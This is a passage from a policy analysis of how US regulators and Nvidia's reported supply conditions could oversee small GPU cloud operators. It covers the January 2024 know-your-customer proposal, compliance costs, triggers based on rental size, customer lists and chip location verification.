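| Stopping service on order | Cheap to carry out, but the operator loses the sales | Staffing is fixed; lost sales grow with the customer | Yes, with an engineer on call at night |

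Stopping service is technically easy, since any company that runs servers can switch them off. Having someone on duty at all hours is harder. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes more than four full-time employees, nearly half the staff of a ten-person company. Such a company would have to rely on an on-call engineer who can be woken by phone.

The lost sales can be worse. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary, brought in most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and an order to cut off a customer that important could bankrupt a small operator. A small operator therefore has more reason than Amazon to delay or contest such an order.

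### The January 2024 proposal

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have put most of these duties into one rule for every US company that sells infrastructure as a service, including US resellers. Its definition of such a service did not mention AI chips, so the rule would have bound even a web host with no GPUs. It also covered free trials and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers.

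Each company would have had to write a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have collected the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment. It would also have logged the IP addresses from which the customer connected. It would have had to identify everyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. It could have verified these people through documents or other methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who they were. It would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. US customers would have been exempt from verification, but the company would still have had to make sure they were American.

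The proposal also included a form of registration. A new company would have had to notify the government before serving its first foreign customer, and every company would have had to certify its program once a year. Companies would have reported their number of employees and customers, a contact person, their foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts they had been unable to verify. This would have given BIS the list of small operators that it still lacks.

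A US company could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent program. The US company would have had to give BIS a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed a problem. A small reseller in Singapore would thus have submitted its paperwork through a US supplier such as Amazon or Microsoft.

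Companies would also have had to report foreign customers' large training runs within 15 days of learning about them. The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer protected the finished model. BIS left the size of a reportable run to later notices. It is often unclear who must report when a cluster is shared, but in one of BIS's examples, company A has to report if it trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in company C's building.

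An operator can take the chip type and dates from its own records. But *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) points out that cloud companies would probably depend on customers for details such as past security breaches. That matters more for a small operator, which is less able to make its largest customer answer.

Finally, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered companies to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, if they were using US services for cyberattacks. Companies would have had 180 days to comply, which is long enough for 1,700 H100s to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so this power would have been of little use against a run already under way.

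Fines could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the government uses the same penalties to enforce most of its economic sanctions.

### What the government expected it to cost

BIS estimated that the rule would cost US companies a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would bind. The low estimate starts from 25 providers and assumes that 20 of them would have to write a program. The high estimate adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them do not sell cloud services. The larger number of companies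 raises the estimate by a factor of 92, while the higher cost per company raises it by only a factor of seven.

These are the high estimates for one company that has foreign resellers:

| Task | Once | Every year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $1,806 | |
| Writing the program | $9,440 | |
| Teaching foreign resellers | $15,730 | |
| Updating the program three times | | $39,624 |
| Annual certification | | $3,617 |
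| Reports on resellers and training runs | | $11,000 |
| Checking 1,000 new accounts | | $38,940 |

Only the last line clearly grows with the number of customers. The other lines total about $81,000 in the first year and $54,000 in later years. A company with no foreign resellers and nothing to report would pay much less, with fixed costs of about $18,000 in the first year on the low estimates.

BIS's cost tables allow 20 minutes to check a new account. That may be enough for a customer who rents one server and pays by credit card, but not for Spring, whose Singapore address did not reveal its Chinese parent. A neocloud has fewer customers than a web host, but each is larger and takes longer to investigate. The tables also leave out software for storing the records securely and the time an operator spends arguing with a customer who refuses to name its owners.

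### The same cost for a small neocloud and for Amazon

Suppose a ten-person neocloud owns 200 H100s and rents them out 70% of the time at $4 an hour each. It takes in $4.9 million a year. The table compares it with CoreWeave in 2025 and with Amazon's cloud business, which takes in about $175 billion a year at the rate implied by Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| | Ten-person neocloud (assumed) | CoreWeave | Amazon's cloud business |
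|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $4.9 million | $5.1 billion | $175 billion |
| $81,000 in fixed first-year costs (BIS's high estimates) | 1.7% | 0.0016% | 0.00005% |
| $300,000 a year for security and compliance staff (assumed) | 6.1% | 0.006% | 0.0002% |

The fixed cost is proportionally about 36,000 times as large for the small neocloud as for Amazon. Amazon would actually spend far more than $81,000 because its program would have to cover many more products and countries, but that spending would still be tiny relative to its size.

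The cost per account burdens the two companies more equally. Checking 50 new foreign customers in a year would cost the neocloud $1,950, or 0.04% of its revenue, while checking a million would cost Amazon $39 million, or 0.02%. A regulator that wants to spare small operators should cut the fixed costs first, for example by publishing a standard program that a company can adopt without hiring a lawyer.

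The proposal did some of this by requiring only that each program suit the company's size and risks, and by letting a US reseller adopt its supplier's program. BIS did not count that saving in its estimates. But flexibility can also be expensive for a small company. A ten-person neocloud would probably prefer a checklist to working out what a "reasonable belief" requires, which Amazon has lawyers to do.

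Companies could also have been exempted from the identification duties if they ran an approved program to detect and prevent abuse. The Commerce Secretary would have consulted the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the head of national intelligence before granting an exemption. A company's board or a senior manager would have had to approve the program, and joining an industry group that shares data on abuse would have improved the company's chances. The group was supposed to help smaller companies with tools and expertise, but large companies would probably still have received most of the exemptions. Exempt companies would still have had to report training runs.

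### No size floor and no final rule

BIS considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea because hackers could use even a small provider to attack the wider network. The proposal began as a measure against hackers, who rent US servers to disguise their location and quickly move to new ones when someone notices. One cheap server is enough for that, so a size cutoff would have made little sense. The argument is much weaker for training runs, which need thousands of chips. Because the proposal covered both problems with one set of duties, it imposed a heavier burden on small companies than the training problem alone would justify.

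Industry had already objected to an earlier version. BIS received 21 comments on a 2021 notice, and most commenters who discussed costs expected a substantial burden. Some thought skilled hackers would get past the checks anyway, and some warned that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds. Others wanted broad coverage and no exemptions. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that cloud companies "vehemently opposed" the rule because of its cost and because sophisticated customers could use fake identification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the security concerns behind the proposal in its comment letter.

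BIS's summary of the 2021 comments does not separate small providers from large ones, and in 2024 the agency was still asking whether small resellers would find it harder to write a program. They probably would, given the fixed costs. But a ten-person company rarely has anyone who reads the Federal Register, so a regulator that waits for comments will mostly hear from the companies that can most easily absorb a fixed cost.

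Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024, with some exemptions to ease the burden, but no final rules came. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, still lists the government as processing the comments it received by April 29, 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also lists the proposal as not enacted. The duties on foreign resellers and training runs were based on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The identity checks come from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so they would be easier to revive.

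### What tests of GPU clouds suggest

Small operators' security practices are some evidence of whether they could comply. When SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds for its March 2025 ratings, Patel and colleagues found that many smaller neoclouds had neither a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls, nor certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Some were official partners of the chip maker AMD, which told SemiAnalysis it was looking into the problem. Lacking SOC 2 was among the most common reasons for a lowest-tier rating, along with setups that exposed customers' traffic to the internet.

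Many operators also had trouble keeping customers apart. A cloud can do this by configuring its network so that one customer's servers cannot reach another's. On InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, this takes several security keys. Patel and colleagues found that few operators knew of these keys, partly because Nvidia had published so little about them. They referred many operators to Nvidia for advice.

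Some clouds put several customers on the same machine or management system and separate them only with containers, a light form of software isolation. Researchers were finding new ways to break out of containers almost every month, including one in September 2024 that affected over 35% of the environments examined. CoreWeave once ran a service with this kind of weak separation but dropped it a couple of years before the ratings.

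Poor separation between customers affects identity checks as well as security. If one customer can break into another's servers, the operator's records may list the wrong user. The operator may also find it hard to cut off one customer without cutting off others.

By November 2025, SemiAnalysis had placed 37 providers in its four recommended tiers and 22 in the "underperforming" one, and could not verify another 26, including Nscale and Megaspeed. Some of the underperformers could move up quickly by getting a security audit or newer chips. Size explains only part of these ratings, since the underperformers included large hosting companies such as OVHcloud, Hetzner and Akamai, and Google was only in the fourth tier in March.

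The ratings measure what customers want, including speed and good support, so a company with a low rating may still be able to check a customer's passport. But the ratings do suggest that a strict security standard would immediately shut out many small providers. Giving operators a year to pass a basic audit would shut out fewer of them.

### Competition or a refuge

The case for exempting small firms is that fixed compliance costs push customers toward the hyperscalers. A neocloud that spends 6% of its revenue on compliance staff has to raise prices or accept lower profits, while the same expense is a negligible share of Amazon's revenue.

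The identity checks alone would probably not have this effect, because neoclouds charge so much less than the big clouds that a cost of 1.7% of revenue makes little difference. Security audits cost more but may also bring in business. Patel and colleagues found that large companies rarely rent from small neoclouds, partly because they do not trust the neoclouds' security, so an operator that passes an audit has a better chance with these customers.

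An exemption also lets customers that want to hide work out which providers to approach. An exemption for small businesses would have covered Nscale in 2025, so it could have rented to Spring without asking who Spring's owners were. Honest small operators would suffer too, because customers that larger clouds had turned away would come to them.

A general exemption therefore seems wrong, but so does applying every duty to every operator. Registration and a basic identity check cost so little that all operators can reasonably bear them, while the expensive duties should depend on what an operator sells.

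### Duties triggered by the size of a rental

A rule can attach the heavier duties to a large rental instead of a large company. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 already does this for Chinese customers. A general version could count each customer's H100-hours, adjusted for faster chips, over any 90 days. The levels here are only an illustration, with prices at $4 per H100-hour and training at 40% utilization:

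| One customer's use in 90 days | Equivalent | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | | Operator registers and takes the customer's name, payment and contact details |
| 700,000 H100-hours | 324 H100s running nonstop; $2.8 million; 10^24 FLOP | Operator investigates the customer's owners and keeps detailed records |
| 7 million H100-hours | 3,240 H100s running nonstop; $28 million; 10^25 FLOP | Operator reports the customer, meets a security standard and can stop service at any hour |

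The ten-person neocloud with 200 H100s could sell at most 432,000 H100-hours in 90 days, so it would never have more than the lightest duties. A provider with 5,000 H100e would have to report a customer only if that customer took about two thirds or more of its capacity. Nscale's contract with Spring, at about 5,200 H100e, would have triggered every duty in the table.

This also keeps the cost in proportion to the sale. Suppose a proper investigation of a customer's owners costs $10,000. That is less than 0.4% of a $2.8 million rental, whether the seller is Amazon or a neocloud with 400 chips. It would be 43% of the $23,000 bill for renting one eight-chip server for a month.

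Counting chip-hours works better than counting chips. A customer who tests 750 H100s for a single day uses 18,000 H100-hours, which is far too few to matter. A customer who keeps 400 for three months uses 864,000. Most large customers reserve chips in advance, so the operator can usually tell from the contract which duties will apply.

The operator has to meet the security standard before the large customer arrives, because it cannot train staff and pass an audit in a week. A small neocloud would have to prepare in advance or turn down its first $28 million contract. The regulator could let it take the customer on the condition that it passes the audit within six months, but the customer's model would be less secure in the meantime.

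Customers can try to stay below a trigger by opening several accounts. The payment and connection details that the 2024 proposal asked for would help an operator notice when five new companies pay from the same bank account or log in from the same address. The operator should then add up their use. Splitting the work among unrelated operators is harder to detect, but if all operators are registered, the regulator can send each of them the name of a suspicious customer and ask what that customer rents.

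## Reaching operators below the cutoff through their suppliers

Some small operators will never register with a regulator, and many are abroad, but they all need chips, which most neoclouds get from Nvidia. A condition that Nvidia attaches to its sales can therefore bind hundreds of companies, including some that are on no government's list. The government only has to deal with Nvidia and a few other chip makers.

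In November 2026 Nvidia and the companies that sell its chips reportedly set several such conditions, mostly to limit how much compute Chinese companies can rent. The evidence for them varies:

| Condition | Original source | Evidence | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator must sell at least 51% of its services to non-Chinese companies | Financial Times, November 3 | Five unnamed people | Neither confirmed nor denied it |
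| Sellers refuse to supply a neocloud that rents any capacity to Chinese companies | CNBC, November 26 | Two unnamed people | No immediate response |
| A neocloud must hand over its customer list before it gets chips | The Information, late November | One news report | Declined to comment |
| Neoclouds outside the US must use software that verifies where their chips are | Nvidia, November 30 | Company statement | Announced it, without a start date |

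### The 51% demand

According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the 51% demand by word of mouth. The demand applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia had set no such limit before. It came two weeks before the US remote-access rule, so Nvidia either expected the rule or had other reasons. Nvidia has not published the limit, but it probably exists in some form, since later news reports describe a limit of about half as Nvidia's own policy.

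Without a written version, operators cannot be sure what the 51% measures. Stan describes a share of services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a share of revenue, and accounts of the CNBC story describe a share of GPUs. The choice of measure can determine whether an operator complies. For example, if a neocloud rents 550 chips to Chinese customers at $3.50 an hour and 450 to others at $4.50, Chinese customers have 55% of the chips but bring in less than 49% of the revenue. It is also unclear whether Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, would count as Chinese.

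For most operators, Nvidia's demand is looser than US law. The law requires a license once a data center gives Chinese companies more than about 758 H100e. Nvidia's 49% limit is higher than that for any operator with more than 1,547 H100e in one data center. A neocloud with 100,000 H100e could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers and still satisfy Nvidia, which is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

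An operator can also meet a percentage limit by adding other customers. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, which would have been far over the limit. Nscale's new contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic would bring it under, even if ByteDance kept all its chips. The demand therefore mainly affects small neoclouds that depend on Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators now have to track what share of their business is Chinese, which some may never have done.

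### Customer lists and refusals

The customer list is a more useful condition for a regulator. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a neocloud must name its customers and the capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates it any chips. Faisal credits The Information, and the original source is probably its newsletter *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, which covers how closely Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, watches who gets chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement.

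A list like this lets Nvidia check whether a neocloud's order matches its customers' needs. If a neocloud orders 2,000 chips and its customers need only 800, it has to explain the other 1,200. Nvidia can also compare lists from different neoclouds, which no single operator can do. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100e from each of three neoclouds stays below the license threshold at each, but its name would appear on all three lists.

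The check fails if the customer uses three front companies, or if the neocloud leaves a customer off the list. A list also goes out of date as soon as the neocloud signs a new customer. Nscale would have listed "Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.", so Nvidia would have had to look up the owner itself. A regulator that relied on such lists should require the neocloud to name each customer's ultimate parent company.

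The companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further than Nvidia. CNBC's two sources said sellers would not supply a neocloud that planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) calls the sellers' messages warnings, which may be a little weaker than a refusal.

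A total ban is much easier to check than a threshold of 49% or 758 chips. Under the new rule, a seller may also need a license depending on what it knows about the data center's customers, and a total ban spares it from estimating anything. Banks do something similar, called de-risking, when they close the accounts of a whole group of customers because investigating each one costs more than the business is worth. The ban goes further than the law. A Chinese toy company can rent eight chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a license for the rental, but a neocloud that accepts its business could lose its supply.

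### What Nvidia can withhold, and for how long

Nvidia's main sanction against a neocloud is to stop selling it chips. A neocloud that gets no new chips for a year loses two thirds of its market share if the world's compute triples in that time. Its older chips also become harder to rent out as competitors install faster ones. This threat is serious for a company that plans to grow, and most neoclouds have borrowed on the assumption that they will.

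Nvidia can withhold money too. Its commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds take effect only if the operator finds financing, builds the data center and gets Nvidia's approval, according to Faisal. Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if the data center they were meant for is late, which gives it some power over the operator between allocation and installation. Faisal does not mention a similar right to take chips back from a neocloud that later takes on a forbidden customer.

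Nvidia can also stop deliveries to a whole region quickly. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new rule. That instruction cut off new supply for small operators there, whether or not they had Chinese customers. A regulator would have needed months to investigate the operators individually, but could have avoided punishing all of them.

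Nvidia has less control over operators once it has delivered their chips. It can refuse support and future orders, but it says it cannot switch chips off remotely. When US policymakers suggested building in such a switch, Nvidia answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company argued that hackers could use them, a reasonable concern because a flaw in one switch could put many data centers at risk.

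An operator that does not want more chips therefore loses fairly little money by breaking its promises. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 were valued at about $45,000 each in Malaysian trade records. A year later, a closely related chip, the B300, rented for $7.19 an hour. A chip rented continuously at that price earns back $45,000 in about 260 days, not counting power, the building or the network. If Nvidia takes nine months to discover a forbidden customer, the operator may already have recovered the price of the chips.

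### Passing the terms down the chain

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may never sign a contract with the neocloud that ends up with them. To bind that neocloud, Nvidia has to require the server maker to include the same terms in its own contract with the distributor, and to make the distributor include them in its contract with the neocloud. Lawyers call these flow-down clauses. The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have applied the same method to foreign resellers.

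For the regulator, the important terms would be:

- The buyer names its customers and their ultimate parents, and reports changes.
- The buyer puts the same terms in its contract with anyone who resells the chips or access to them.
- The seller may inspect the site and refuse further deliveries.
- The seller passes its delivery records up to the chip maker or directly to the regulator.

Nvidia apparently undercounted Megaspeed's chips by 50,000 because Megaspeed bought some through hardware partners. A chip maker that does not know where its chips went cannot enforce conditions on the company that has them. Distributors may resist giving the chip maker records of where the chips went, since it could then sell to their customers directly. They could send the records to the regulator instead.

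Every company in the chain also has to be honest. US prosecutors have charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan. The charges are unproven, but they concern the kind of company that would have to enforce the terms. The regulator should therefore compare the records of buyers and sellers instead of relying on either alone.

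Smaller sellers will have to learn the new requirements quickly. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and opened its Asian hub in Malaysia in 2026. Such a company is well placed to check its local customers because it knows them better than Nvidia does, but it also depends on their orders for revenue.

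Most neoclouds borrow to buy chips, so their lenders could add terms of their own. A lender wants to know whether the customer will pay and may not care who trains a model. That could explain why the $105 million loan agreement for Nscale's chips at Glomfjord names Spring but not ByteDance. A regulator could require lenders to ask who the customer's ultimate parent is, which would add little work to a loan of that size.

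Landlords are less suitable. A landlord could require a tenant to register with the regulator, but could enforce this only by evicting the tenant or cutting power to the whole site.

### Location checks

The condition in Nvidia's November 30 statement is the best documented of the four. Nvidia will require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and apply the US remote-access rule worldwide.

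Fleet Intelligence uses server data and signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's response within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A response from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

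The tool uses attestation to prove which chip is responding. The chip signs a report about itself with a secret key. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That excludes the H100 and the A100, which many small operators still rent out. Voltgrid News adds that a well-funded adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

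The same article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, that signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to detect that a server has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but two neighboring data centers would look the same, and so might Singapore and Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

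Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. The 2,304 chips that Spring rented are in Norway, as stated in the paperwork, so they would have passed every check. Location software therefore helps against smuggling but hardly at all against remote rental, the subject of the November rule. It is most useful to a regulator for counting chips. If an operator reports 1,000 chips and the software detects 1,700 in its building, the regulator can ask the operator to explain the difference.

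The tool is still far from covering the many small operators. It covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as Nscale plans to install at its Texas site alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to a neocloud that refuses, or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips, so operators could not avoid it by switching to another US chip maker.

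### Chips that Nvidia's conditions miss

Chips already in use are the largest gap at first. The 51% demand applies only to new contracts, and chip makers had already shipped about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The gap shrinks as the market grows. If the world's compute triples each year, chips sold before the conditions began make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But an operator can still run a training job on an H100 as well in 2028 as in 2026.

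Second-hand chips may be a bigger problem. Stan reports that since the November rule took effect, sellers have offered thousands of B300s for resale, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. A few thousand would equip a larger cluster than the one at Glomfjord. A second-hand buyer has made no promises to Nvidia unless the first owner had to pass on the terms. US export law still applies to the chips, but BIS may not know who has them.

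Some of this resale helps the regulator, because Asian data centers are looking for US customers, who are much easier to identify and take to court. Other chips will go to whoever pays most. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million, a figure that predates the new rule. Prices that high give distributors a reason not to check who their buyers are.

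Nvidia also has less power when chips are plentiful, because a neocloud that can buy from many well-stocked sellers does not need to please Nvidia. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, and the hourly rental price of a B300 fell about 7% in a month. GPU prices had been rising for most of 2026, so this may only be a short disruption while sellers find new customers for chips they can no longer use to serve Chinese customers. If the oversupply lasts, a government that depends on scarcity to enforce its rules will need another method.

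A neocloud can also buy chips from other makers. AMD sells to neoclouds, and Google's chips are beginning to reach data centers outside Google, but Nvidia's private conditions do not apply to either company. A government could impose the same conditions on every chip maker under its authority, as the United States already does with export licenses. It could not bind Huawei, but Huawei makes few chips, which limits the clusters its customers can build.

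### Who decides who may compute

Conditions on sales give Nvidia wide discretion over other companies' customers. No law allows 49% Chinese business but forbids 51%. A foreign cloud company that invested in Malaysia when such business was legal can lose its supply because of a phone call from a sales representative. Udinmwen quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business".

Defenders can reply that companies generally may choose their customers, and that Nvidia has to ask questions to comply with US law. These points justify checks that the law requires, but they are a weaker defense of a limit that Nvidia invented. The government could write and publish the conditions, leaving Nvidia only to apply them. Operators would then at least know whether the 51% refers to revenue or chips.

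Nvidia's commercial interests make its discretion more worrying. Its biggest customers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, while neoclouds build none, as Tunguz points out. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* gives that dependence as a reason for Huang to invest in neoclouds and AI firms. Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Nvidia could be lenient with a neocloud that owes it money, or use a compliance question to delay one that is considering AMD.

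Strict enforcement also costs Nvidia sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was $107.6 billion, so the reduction would be 10% to 14% of a year's revenue at that rate. Nvidia's interests on Chinese demand therefore differ considerably from the government's, and a limit of 49% looks like a compromise between them.

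One could reply that Nvidia has even more to lose by angering Washington. It needs licenses for many of its exports, and the government has let it sell H200 chips in China only to "approved customers". But Nvidia can also influence the government. Newsday connects the approval of those sales with chief executive Jensen Huang's close relationship with President Trump. A small regulator may find it difficult to discipline a company with that kind of access to the president.

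Customer lists raise a different problem because Nvidia can learn from them which AI developers are expanding, how much compute they want and which neoclouds are winning contracts. Nvidia invests in some of these companies and has itself rented out compute. Even if nobody at Nvidia misuses a list, a developer may not want a company that invests in its competitors to know its plans for next year.

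Nvidia could keep the lists away from its sales and investment staff, but outsiders could not easily verify this. Sending the lists to the regulator instead would be safer. The regulator would check the names, compare them with other neoclouds' lists and tell Nvidia only whether it may ship. Nvidia would need nothing more to comply. But the regulator would have to answer quickly, because a neocloud loses market share while it waits.

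A neocloud that Nvidia refuses has nowhere to appeal and may not learn the reason. Chips have been scarce, so Nvidia can say it had none to spare. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had created a board committee to oversee export compliance. It also plans to hire a chief compliance officer. These steps may make its decisions more consistent, but both the committee and the officer work for Nvidia. If the government required the refusal, the government should give the neocloud written reasons, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal to an official outside the company.

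### Compared with binding each operator directly

A regulator could instead register or license every operator. These options differ mainly in how many companies it deals with and how long it keeps its power over them:

| | Conditions on chip sales | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the regulator deals with | A few chip makers and their main sellers | Several hundred operators | Several hundred operators, each in detail |
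| Power after delivery | Weak | Continues, if the operator is within reach | Continues, if the operator is within reach |
| Operators it misses | Buyers of second-hand chips, resellers without chips | Those that stay silent | Those that stay silent |
| An operator's protection against a wrong decision | Little or none | Seldom needs any | Reasons and an appeal |

The US validated end user program already approves data center operators one by one after vetting their safeguards, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. This vetting gives the government much better information than a sales representative's phone call. It suits a company building a 200-megawatt campus, but vetting several hundred small neoclouds would take a large staff, and many of them would wait a long time for their chips.

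Registration is cheap by comparison. BIS estimated that an annual certification would cost $1,700 to $3,600. At that rate, registering all 209 providers on SemiAnalysis's 2025 list would cost them $355,000 to $752,000 a year in total, less than the price of 20 GB300s. Cost is not a good reason, then, to leave oversight of small operators to Nvidia, though registration does nothing about an operator that ignores the requirement.

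The two methods work better together. The government could forbid chip makers and their sellers to supply any operator without a registration number. A neocloud in Malaysia that could otherwise ignore a form from Washington would then have to complete it to get chips. Nvidia would check a number instead of judging a company's customers, and the regulator would make the decisions that companies should be able to appeal. Sellers would report deliveries under the same number, so the regulator could compare them with the chips the operator says it has.

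Second-hand buyers could be required to have a registration number before the seller transfers any chips, and chip makers could refuse to support chips whose owner has none. Resellers of cloud access buy no chips, so the cloud company that supplies them would have to ask for the number instead. A front company could still register under a false owner, but it would have to do so before it got any compute.
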